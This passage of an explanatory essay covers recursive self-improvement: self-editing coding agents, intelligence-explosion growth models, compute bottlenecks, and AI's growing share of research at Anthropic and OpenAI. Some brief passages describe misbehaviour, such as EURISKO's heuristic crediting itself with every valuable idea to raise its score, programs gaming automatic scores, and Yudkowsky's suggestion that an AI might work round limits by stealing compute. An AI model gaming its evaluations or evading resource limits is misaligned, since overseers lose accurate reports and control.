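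The run stopped after 80 rounds because the researchers had planned 80, and they don't know whether a longer run would have gone further. There is reason to doubt it, because in October 2024 Anthropic reported that the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49 per cent of SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold written by Anthropic's engineers. Zhang and colleagues tested on a subset, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the self-editing agent seems to have improved its scaffold from a poor one to about the level of a good one. Going far beyond that would probably take a better model.

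### AlphaEvolve and the cost of training its own model

Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It mostly improves programs other than itself, but one of those programs helps to train Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve runs on.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as a form of genetic algorithm in which the candidate solutions are programs. A language model changes some of the better programs, and an evaluator scores the results. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), people write the instructions, the starting program and the evaluator for each problem. AlphaEvolve can revise some of the instructions it gives the language model, but it cannot change the evaluator or the model.

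Google measured AlphaEvolve's effects on its own operations. The system found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in the company's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide. It also sped up an operation used in training Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent. By Amdahl's law, that operation must have taken up only about 5 per cent of the training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could have saved.

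These savings are worth a lot of money to a company of Google's size. They are small as self-improvement, since it would take about 70 successive gains of 1 per cent to double the speed of training. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and noted that each cycle of the loop takes months, because the next version of AlphaEvolve must wait for a new model. They did not measure whether the time saved made the next model better at finding improvements.

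Other groups have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems, so the approach doesn't depend on Google's private models.

### Good coders and good ancestors

The Darwin Gödel Machine is more likely to choose high-scoring agents as parents, on the assumption that an agent that codes well will produce good descendants. Wenyi Wang and colleagues tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) and found that an agent's own score was a poor predictor of how well its descendants would do.

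Suppose that agent P solves 45 per cent of the tasks and its three children solve 40, 41 and 42 per cent. Agent Q solves 38 per cent, and its children solve 44, 47 and 49 per cent. P is the better coder, but modifying Q produces better agents. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate an agent's promise from the results of its whole clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, calls this measure clade-level metaproductivity. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure for every agent could do as well as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. A real system has to estimate it from the descendants it has already created and tested.

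Their system beat both the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA while using less computing time. Its best agent, running on GPT-5, matched the best human-designed agents on a smaller version of SWE-bench. The language model stayed fixed here too, as did the procedure for estimating each agent's promise. Even within coding, a higher score did not reliably mean a greater capacity for further improvement, which weakens Sakana AI's inference.

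Developers have also tried to base each edit on more evidence. In earlier systems, an agent usually edits itself after looking at one failure on one task, and that failure may have had an unusual cause. The system in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) first compares results across several tasks and related agents, which should help it distinguish a general weakness from a one-off failure.

### Did the ability to improve itself improve?

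The most direct test of this question comes from *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that can edit its own improvement procedure. The system is a single program in which one part does the task and another, the improver, rewrites the whole program, including itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, people wrote the instructions that o1 used to diagnose an agent's failures, and no agent could change them. In the main *Hyperagents* experiments, the language models, the scoring and the method for choosing parents stayed fixed.

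This made no visible difference in coding, where the new system rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on the full Polyglot benchmark and the original rose from 14.2 to 30.7. It did much better outside coding, where being good at the task doesn't help a program edit itself. One task was to predict whether conferences had accepted AI papers. The best programs scored 0.71 on new papers, compared with 0.0 when the original improver made all the changes. Another task was to write the rewards used to train a simulated four-legged robot, where the best programs scored 0.37, compared with 0.21. When the researchers adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine to these tasks by hand, it did nearly as well as the new system, and the differences were not statistically significant.

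The researchers then measured the improvers themselves. They took each improver, froze it, and gave it a task it had never seen: grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems as human experts had graded them. It could create up to 50 new versions of the grading program. Its result was

gain = test score of the best new version − test score of the starting version

Freezing the improver matters because the result then depends on how good it already was, not on what it might learn during the test. These are the median gains over five runs:

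| What the test started with | Gain |
|---|---|
| Original improver and original task program | 0.00 |
| Both parts from earlier hyperagent runs | 0.63 |
| Improver from those runs, original task program | 0.62 |
| Original improver, task program from those runs | 0.10 |

The third row shows that nearly all the benefit came from the improver. It had learned something on paper review and robots that helped it with mathematics grading. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained 0.00 on the same test, so they had become better at their tasks without becoming better at improving in general. (The test leaves open whether they had become better at improving coding agents.)

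The hyperagents' improvers had developed practices familiar to human engineers. One wrote code to record every version's score and calculate whether recent versions were doing better than earlier ones. Notes were also stored. In one, the program recorded that its latest paper reviewer had become far too lenient, accepting 94 per cent of papers, and planned a stricter version.

The rise from 0.00 to 0.63 is less dramatic than it looks. The original grading program scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, not because the language model couldn't grade mathematics. Part of the improvers' new skill was therefore getting a broken program to work on an unfamiliar task. This skill is useful and general, but each program can be repaired this way only once.

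A longer experiment suggests the gains levelled off. The researchers let the improvers keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds of mathematics grading. Those with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. The experienced improvers had already reached 0.63 in 50 rounds while frozen, so 150 more rounds with self-editing added almost nothing. A grader designed by people scored 0.67, which suggests the fixed language model left little room to go higher. Zhang and colleagues see possible signs of compounding but say the results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

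### Systems that change their weights

Unlike the coding agents, a few systems change the model's weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT trained a model to write its own training examples. The model reads a passage and writes notes listing facts that follow from it. Gradient descent then adjusts its weights to fit these notes, and the changed model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. If it does well, the researchers train the original model to write more notes of that kind.

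After training on the passage alone, the model answered 33.5 per cent of the questions correctly. Adding its first attempts at notes raised the score to 39.7 per cent. After two rounds of practice at writing notes, it scored 47 per cent, slightly better than with notes by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. The model had therefore become better at teaching itself as well as better informed. But when it learned one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. People also supplied the questions and the training procedure, which did not change.

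ThetaEvolve, which Yiping Wang and colleagues presented later that year, does something similar with an AlphaEvolve-style search. As a small open model proposes changes to programs, reinforcement learning adjusts its weights to make successful changes more likely. The trained model made faster progress than the untrained one, both on the problem used in training and on new ones. Its ability to improve programs had again measurably increased, but it was not improving the code that trained it.

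None of these systems designs and trains a more capable general successor by itself. Zhang and colleagues hoped in 2025 that agents would eventually rewrite the code that trains their models, but left this for later because training a large model takes so much compute.

### What people still supplied

Most of these systems did not change their underlying language model, which people improved separately. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent raised its score by 9.5 points without any further self-editing.

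People also designed the loop. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, argue that this limits existing systems, because a procedure that suits an agent at first may stop working well as the agent becomes more capable or moves to another kind of task. Later work has let systems change parts of the loop themselves, one at a time. Hyperagents can edit the improver, and in a preliminary experiment they also edited the rule that picks parents. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes another system, Dream-RSI, that improves its exploration strategy by replaying records of past searches. The coding agent that carries out the strategy stays the same.

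Nobody has had much success with self-rewriting programs without an automatic score. The language-model systems described here made dozens or thousands of changes, too many for a person to judge one by one, and many were useless or harmful. Programming suits these systems because a computer can run the tests and count how many pass. But a program can raise its score without improving, as one of EURISKO's heuristics did by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of every valuable idea.

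When work has no exact score, researchers have to use a substitute. The hyperagents' score for paper review measured how well they predicted the decisions of conference reviewers, who often disagree with one another. A program could score well by learning what reviewers tend to like, without being able to tell whether a paper's results are true.

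## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

The hyperagents gained almost nothing from their last 150 rounds of self-editing, perhaps because their language model stayed fixed. A system that could also improve its language model might keep improving, or it might level off later. The outcome depends on what *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI reinvests when it uses its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and the return is the extra thinking it gains. Good was certain of an explosion, but Yudkowsky considered the size of the return an open question, closer to economics than to computer science.

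### A chain reaction

Yudkowsky illustrates the question with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. Let k be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. After n generations, one neutron has become kⁿ neutrons. If k is 0.9, the generations shrink (1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on) and add up to only 10 neutrons. If k is above 1, the number grows until something stops it.

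Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. They doubled this slowly because about 0.6 per cent of them came late, from the breakdown of fission products, and without these k would have been below 1. If k had been 1.0006 from the prompt neutrons alone, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of a chain reaction depends on both k and how long each generation takes. An AI that rewrites its software likewise gets its return sooner than one that needs a new chip factory.

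Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI might look for a way round whatever was holding it back, unlike the uranium bricks in his analogy, which don't push a control rod back out.

Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. If k is below 1, self-improvement stalls. For example, an AI might put 1,000 units of work into improving itself and get back only the natural logarithm of that, 6.908 units. If it adds these to the original 1,000 and tries again, it gets 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. Millions of machines as clever as John von Neumann would then achieve little more than one. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the world economy. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it. If k is far above 1, an intelligence explosion follows, which is what Yudkowsky expected.

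One of his reasons came from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving a brain did not seem to get drastically harder. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", and it is weak evidence about research, since natural selection doesn't get better at selecting as brains improve. His stronger reason was that human knowledge has compounded although brains stayed the same, so an AI that also improves its own mind should grow faster. This doesn't establish how much faster, or whether that would be fast enough.

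### The growth equation

Economists have a standard equation for this kind of problem. Let S be the level of software, meaning how much useful thinking a fixed set of chips can do, and let R be the research input, meaning the amount of research work going on. Both equal 1 at the start. Then

(dS/dt)/S = S^(−β) R^λ

The left side is the proportional growth rate of software, with time t measured in units that make this rate 1 at the start. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate to 2^(−0.5), or 71 per cent, of what it was. The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2^0.7, or 1.62, times as fast. The gain is less than double because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

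As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. But suppose that AI does all of it, on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to S, and the equation becomes

(dS/dt)/S = S^(λ−β)

With the values above, each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 1.62 × 0.71, or 1.15. Progress speeds up whenever λ is greater than β, or equivalently when the returns parameter r = λ/β is above 1. This parameter is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles, and here it is 1.4.

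If λ − β is 0.2, each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before, because the time is multiplied by 2^(−0.2). If λ − β is −0.2, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer.

| | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6.9 months |
| Third doubling | 4.5 months | 7.9 months |
| Total for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 35 months | 121 months |
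| Total for 20 doublings (about a millionfold) | 43 months | 605 months |
| Total for endlessly many doublings | 46 months | no limit |

The 46 months are the sum of the whole series, 6 / (1 − 2^(−0.2)). Solomonoff called this the infinity point. No real software can reach it, because a fixed set of chips performs a fixed number of operations per second and every task takes at least some operations. If a program already uses half of what a chip can do, better use of the chip can at most double its speed. As software gets close to such limits, β rises and r falls towards zero.

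The limits may be a long way off. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden assume that software could become between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude more efficient after AI takes over the research. Even the low end of that range is about 20 doublings, so in the example the limit would end the acceleration only about three months before the 46 months are up. They guess that a software explosion has about a 60 per cent chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of fitting more than ten years into the same time.

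The equation also treats progress as continuous, although new models arrive one at a time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't reach infinity by a fixed date unless the time each loop takes falls rapidly towards zero. Suppose every new model takes three months to train, and successive models are 2, 4, 8 and 16 times as good as their predecessors. Software then improves about 1,000-fold in a year. If this pattern continues, growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

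Setting R proportional to S also assumes that AI does all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the period before that, when better AI does more research with the same compute and takes over tasks that previously only people could do. The tasks in that model depend on one another, so the ones left to people hold back the rest.

### What r might be

Researchers can estimate r from past growth rates. If software has been growing at a steady rate, the increase in research must have offset the increasing difficulty of the problems, so r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input. For example, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses a study that found many kinds of algorithms typically became 28 per cent more efficient each year. The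 number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year, which gives an r of about 4. Eth and Davidson advise taking this figure with "an especially large grain of salt".

Eth and Davidson put more weight on estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Its central estimates of r are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of planning under constraints), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to advanced AI, but its likely range is 0.8 to 2.4, so the estimate doesn't show whether the true value is above or below 1. More recently, Ho and Whitfill found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence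 explosion?* (2026).

Eth and Davidson then adjust their estimate by judgement. They raise it to between 1 and 4, because measures of efficiency leave out better scaffolds and entirely new abilities. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more and more chips for their experiments and the AI researchers in this scenario would not. If λ is 1, each doubling takes twice as long as the last at the low end of this range, and 29 per cent less time at the high end. They conclude that an explosion is at least decently likely but that nobody can be confident either way. That seems fair, though both adjustments are about as large as the quantity being estimated.

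According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the simple model also overstates the case for an explosion if some of the improvement credited to researchers came from software progress in other fields. Ho and Whitfill write that the whole debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and they want experiments to replace some of the guesswork.

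### Whether scarce compute blocks the loop

Finding a better algorithm takes experiments as well as ideas. If a million AI systems doing this research had to share the chips that a thousand human researchers used before, most of them might spend their time waiting for results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, split research input into thinking and compute for experiments, and asked how easily one can replace the other. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, enough thinking can make up for scarce compute, for example through better-designed experiments. If it is below 1, scarce compute limits progress however much thinking there is.

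The condition for an explosion depends on σ:

- If σ is above 1, it is the same as before, λ > β.
- If σ is exactly 1, research input is K^γ L^(1−γ), where γ is the weight of compute, and the condition becomes (1 − γ)λ > β.
- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, so ideas must get easier to find as software improves.

The middle case already makes an explosion much harder. If γ is two thirds, r must be above 3, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. In the last case, a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu think is implausible.

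The estimate of σ comes from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and chips between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that time, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee, which gave a σ of 2.58. At that value, halving the relative price of compute leads a company to use about six times as much per researcher.

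But the largest models grew too, so experiments close to their size needed more and more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version that counts near-full-size experiments instead of raw compute. This version gave a σ of −0.10. In the theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments. The same data thus suggest that an explosion is plausible if small experiments are good enough, but not if experiments have to grow with the largest models.

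The data aren't enough to determine which result is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. A later estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. An error that stayed the same every year wouldn't affect σ, but if the ratio changed over the years, both results could be wrong.

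Eth and Davidson give several reasons to think that small experiments may be enough. More efficient algorithms make each experiment need less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI systems doing the research could also check every experiment for bugs before running it and stop it as soon as the answer was clear.

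These replies work less well for ideas that help only at large scale. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few such ideas, whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. If so, a company with a fixed number of chips would have trouble finding the next one or benefiting from it. The same article holds that earlier estimates of how fast software has improved were too low, which makes an explosion more likely. Nobody has worked out which effect is larger. Researchers may have found ideas that suit large training runs because they expected more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they would have a reason to look for ideas that suit small ones.

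A compute bottleneck could limit how much software progress speeds up and still allow a great deal of it. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a case where σ is about 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress at most about 30 times faster. At that pace, a year's progress would take about 12 days, at least until ideas got harder to find.

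Training time is a separate obstacle, because researchers can't use a model until its training run ends, no matter how many of them there are. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company can give the next model 10 times the effective training and still finish in a third of the time. The loop could then get faster, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* requires, but each model would be less capable than if the whole gain had gone into training it.

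### How strong the feedback is now

The estimates of r concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also measure the loop as it is today, when AI does only part of it. They ask whether progress would keep speeding up with no growth in the number of people or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It requires that

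(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research) × (effect of efficiency on AI capability) > 1

The return to research corresponds to r. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 (the number e) raises the score by about 6.5 points. The remaining factor therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

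The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive, but engineers at Anthropic have since reported a fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, and even a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point. At that rate, the loop would have a little over half the strength it needs.

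This conclusion depends heavily on its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. That would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent per point, so a gain of 9 per cent would be enough. Recent gains may also be larger than the average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those was worth 19 per cent. But if engineers overstate how much AI helps them, the loop is weaker than these figures suggest. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

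Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical. Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, estimates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He bases his chart of the loop on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, who find that the loop falls short by a factor of less than two. A lower estimate of how much AI helps researchers is enough to produce a gap of Naam's size. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Replacing the fourfold gain with those figures makes the loop about four to seven times too weak. Naam still expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies, and he notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

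The loop can be weak today even if r is above 1, because people still do much of the research and a better AI speeds up only part of it. The gain per point may rise as AI takes over more. We therefore can't conclude from today's figure that a fully automated loop would die out, or from an estimate of r that an explosion is under way.

The numbers given by Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that a stronger loop would leave less money for experiments, which brings back the problem of scarce compute. They cite an older estimate that one more point on the index is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. In their model, the effect of that point on research as a whole is this percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI. To reach the threshold of 15 per cent, that share would have to be between about half and all of the budget.

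There is also some direct evidence that AI agents doing research stop finding improvements sooner than people do. METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but after a few thousand dollars per run they made almost no further progress. Human contributors' gains cost more at first, at roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up, but tailed off much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one narrow task, and better models may get further.

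AI may also improve some parts of training much more than others. If AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for a step that uses half the total, then by Amdahl's law the total can fall by no more than half until somebody improves the rest. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and for a while it could look just like the beginning of an explosion.

### Ideas that get harder to find

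The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones, so the growth that an explosion requires is unlikely to last. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who studied research productivity in several industries and found that the chip industry needed about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971 to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Thorstad thinks that sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim, and that its defenders have not given enough evidence for it.

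The chip figures support his conclusion less than they seem to. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about 4 times, so r is about 5, well above 1. Research productivity fell by a factor of 18 because β is greater than zero, which everyone in this dispute accepts. An explosion requires β to be smaller than λ, which is possible even when each idea is harder to find than the last. The chip industry did not explode, because its researchers were people, whose number grew slowly, and better chips did not design their own successors or build the factories.

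Thorstad's argument is stronger when he asks why r should stay above 1 for so long. The past estimates cover a few decades at most, during which people did the research and had a growing supply of chips to do it on. They don't show that λ will stay above β through the next 20 doublings.

He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear improvement in what computers achieve, as in chess. This is close to Yudkowsky's fizzle, but how bad it is depends on the scale used to measure improvement. On the usual chess rating scale, 400 extra points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so when a rating rises linearly, the odds grow exponentially. The relevant measure for an intelligence explosion is how much research a better AI gets done, and few people have measured that.

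### One project or a whole economy

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson objected to the idea that one AI project could race ahead of everyone else. He argued that most progress comes from many small innovations, which firms across the economy find, sell and copy. A project that improves itself a little faster than its rivals would still depend on them for nearly everything it uses. Yudkowsky answered that economic history is a poor guide here because the innovators in it couldn't redesign their own brains.

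Hanson mainly disputed where an explosion would happen. He has predicted that advanced AI could make the world economy double in anywhere from a month to a year. In the growth equation, S can be the software of one company or of an entire industry. But if r is above 1 only for the industry as a whole, because each company relies on ideas from the others, then progress at a company that works alone and keeps its discoveries secret could still fizzle out.

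The evidence on the size of innovations is mixed. Epoch AI found that a few scale-dependent changes may account for much of the gain in efficiency, which is evidence against Hanson's picture of many small steps. But those changes help only with very large numbers of chips, which are expensive and come from other companies. AI developers also depend on suppliers of data, and Epoch AI thinks better data may explain most software progress. In both respects, AI companies look more like Hanson's firms than like a program rewriting itself in isolation.

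### What depends on code and what on compute

Read-write access allows R to rise with S, because every copy of an AI researcher can start using a better algorithm within a day. It also shortens each cycle of improvement when only the scaffold changes. The economic models assume both effects, so there is little dispute about them. But access doesn't make good edits easier to find, so it leaves β unchanged.

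The dispute over compute is larger. Eth and Davidson halve their estimate of r because the supply of chips would be fixed. Whitfill and Wu get opposite answers depending on how large an experiment has to be. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could get round a shortage of compute by rewriting its software or buying or stealing time on other people's machines. An AI that runs on a small fraction of the world's computers may be able to do that, but one that already needs the largest data centres has much less room to grow.

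In practice, the supply of chips wouldn't be fixed. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which companies spend on more chips and data to make AI more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues show that this feedback can produce self-sustaining acceleration even when software improvements alone would not. The acceleration would be slower because it requires building factories and power stations, much as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's pile.

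## How much of AI research AI systems now do

The self-rewriting programs described earlier mostly left their language model unchanged. AI companies do improve the model, and they now use many copies of the current one to help build the next.

Suppose a researcher at one of these companies suspects that a different mixture of training text would make the next model better at mathematics. She describes the idea to an agent, which writes the code, trains a few small models on the new mixture, fixes any crashes and reports the scores. Thousands of other copies of the agent do similar work for her colleagues. People then choose which changes go into the next large training run. Months later, that run produces a new model, and copies of it replace the old ones, whose weights never changed.

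This is much closer to Good's ultraintelligent machine, which designs a better machine, than to Yudkowsky's seed AI, which rewrites itself. But Good's machine would have designed its successor by itself, and today's agents do only parts of the job. The best match among the stages Yudkowsky described in 2002 is the one where the AI does a significant share of the work while the programmers still make nearly all the creative progress. It is hard to say how large that share is, because nearly all the measurements come from the companies that build the AI.

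### What Anthropic counts

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic counts the lines that its records attribute to Claude. Other software generated some of the remaining lines, so people may have typed well under 20 per cent. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

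The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines measure quantity, not quality. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic is unlikely to have given anyone that long, so the fixes were useful but didn't save four years of work.

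A second measure, the R&D Automation Index, covers research as well as code. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, works out a solution, tests it and deploys it without people. At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic rated 26 per cent of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

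"Leads" is a strong word for Claude's role, since a person still chooses the task and writes the prompt. Anthropic used its own models to rate the levels from Slack messages and other internal records. It concedes that there is no standard method for this and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A share like this can also rise very fast when many tasks move from one level to the next at about the same time, even if Claude's usefulness grew only moderately.

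A third measure, which doesn't rely on anyone's opinion, is a test Anthropic runs whenever it releases a model. The model is given code that trains a small AI system and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of tests for correctness. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

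The models can be compared fairly because they are given the same task and timed the same way, but the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Engineers have already worked hard on the code that trains large commercial models, so there is far less inefficiency to remove. For example, AlphaEvolve's improvement to one operation in Gemini's training shortened the training by only 1 per cent.

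### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

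OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them and to sort the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, so the true success rates are lower if many of those tasks were failures.

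The interventions don't contradict OpenAI's claim, because its definition allows for human direction, and human interns need help too. But a researcher who has to check on an agent several times a day can't fully hand over the task. An agent also has more chances to go wrong on problems that take days than on problems that take hours.

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of work by a person. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the people's. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Four agents might spend a day on four versions of an experiment, and the researcher might use only one. The median researcher uses more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about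 $150,000 over 250 working days, so OpenAI clearly values the work highly.

Researchers also ran more experiments each in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. They had much more compute, which would have allowed more experiments even without better agents. Fewer researchers now ask colleagues for technical help, which is better evidence that their daily work has changed. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

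### Choosing what to work on

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output in every phase grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the total. That fraction is limited evidence of how much planning the agents do, because OpenAI measured the volume of text, and a decision takes fewer words than a program, whoever makes it. OpenAI separately states that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

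Anthropic tested a small part of this judgement. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher went in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models only what had happened up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51 per cent of cases and the newer Mythos Preview's in 64 per cent.

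The test favours the models because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen poorly. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If a working day contained equal numbers of both kinds of moment, a model that did as well as Mythos Preview on the first kind and averaged 20 per cent on the second would win about 42 per cent overall. That would make it a useful second opinion but not a replacement for the researcher.

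Anthropic argues that AI can greatly speed up progress even if it never learns to choose good problems. In its view, most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and brilliant new ideas are years apart. This probably describes most of the hours researchers work. But if choosing the wrong experiment wastes a week of scarce compute, the choice matters a lot even if it takes little time to make.

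### Two tests of whole research projects

In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents ran an entire project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The stronger model learns from the weaker one's answers, some of which are wrong. The score is the part of the possible improvement that a method recovers,

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the floor is how well the weak supervisor does by itself and the ceiling is how well the stronger model does after training on correct answers. With a floor of 60 per cent and a ceiling of 80, recovering 97 per cent of the gap would mean a result of 79.4.

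Two human researchers recovered 23 per cent in about a week. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, shared findings and recovered 97 per cent, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of compute. If the two people worked 40 hours each, the agents had ten times as many hours, though each cost only $22.50. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells.

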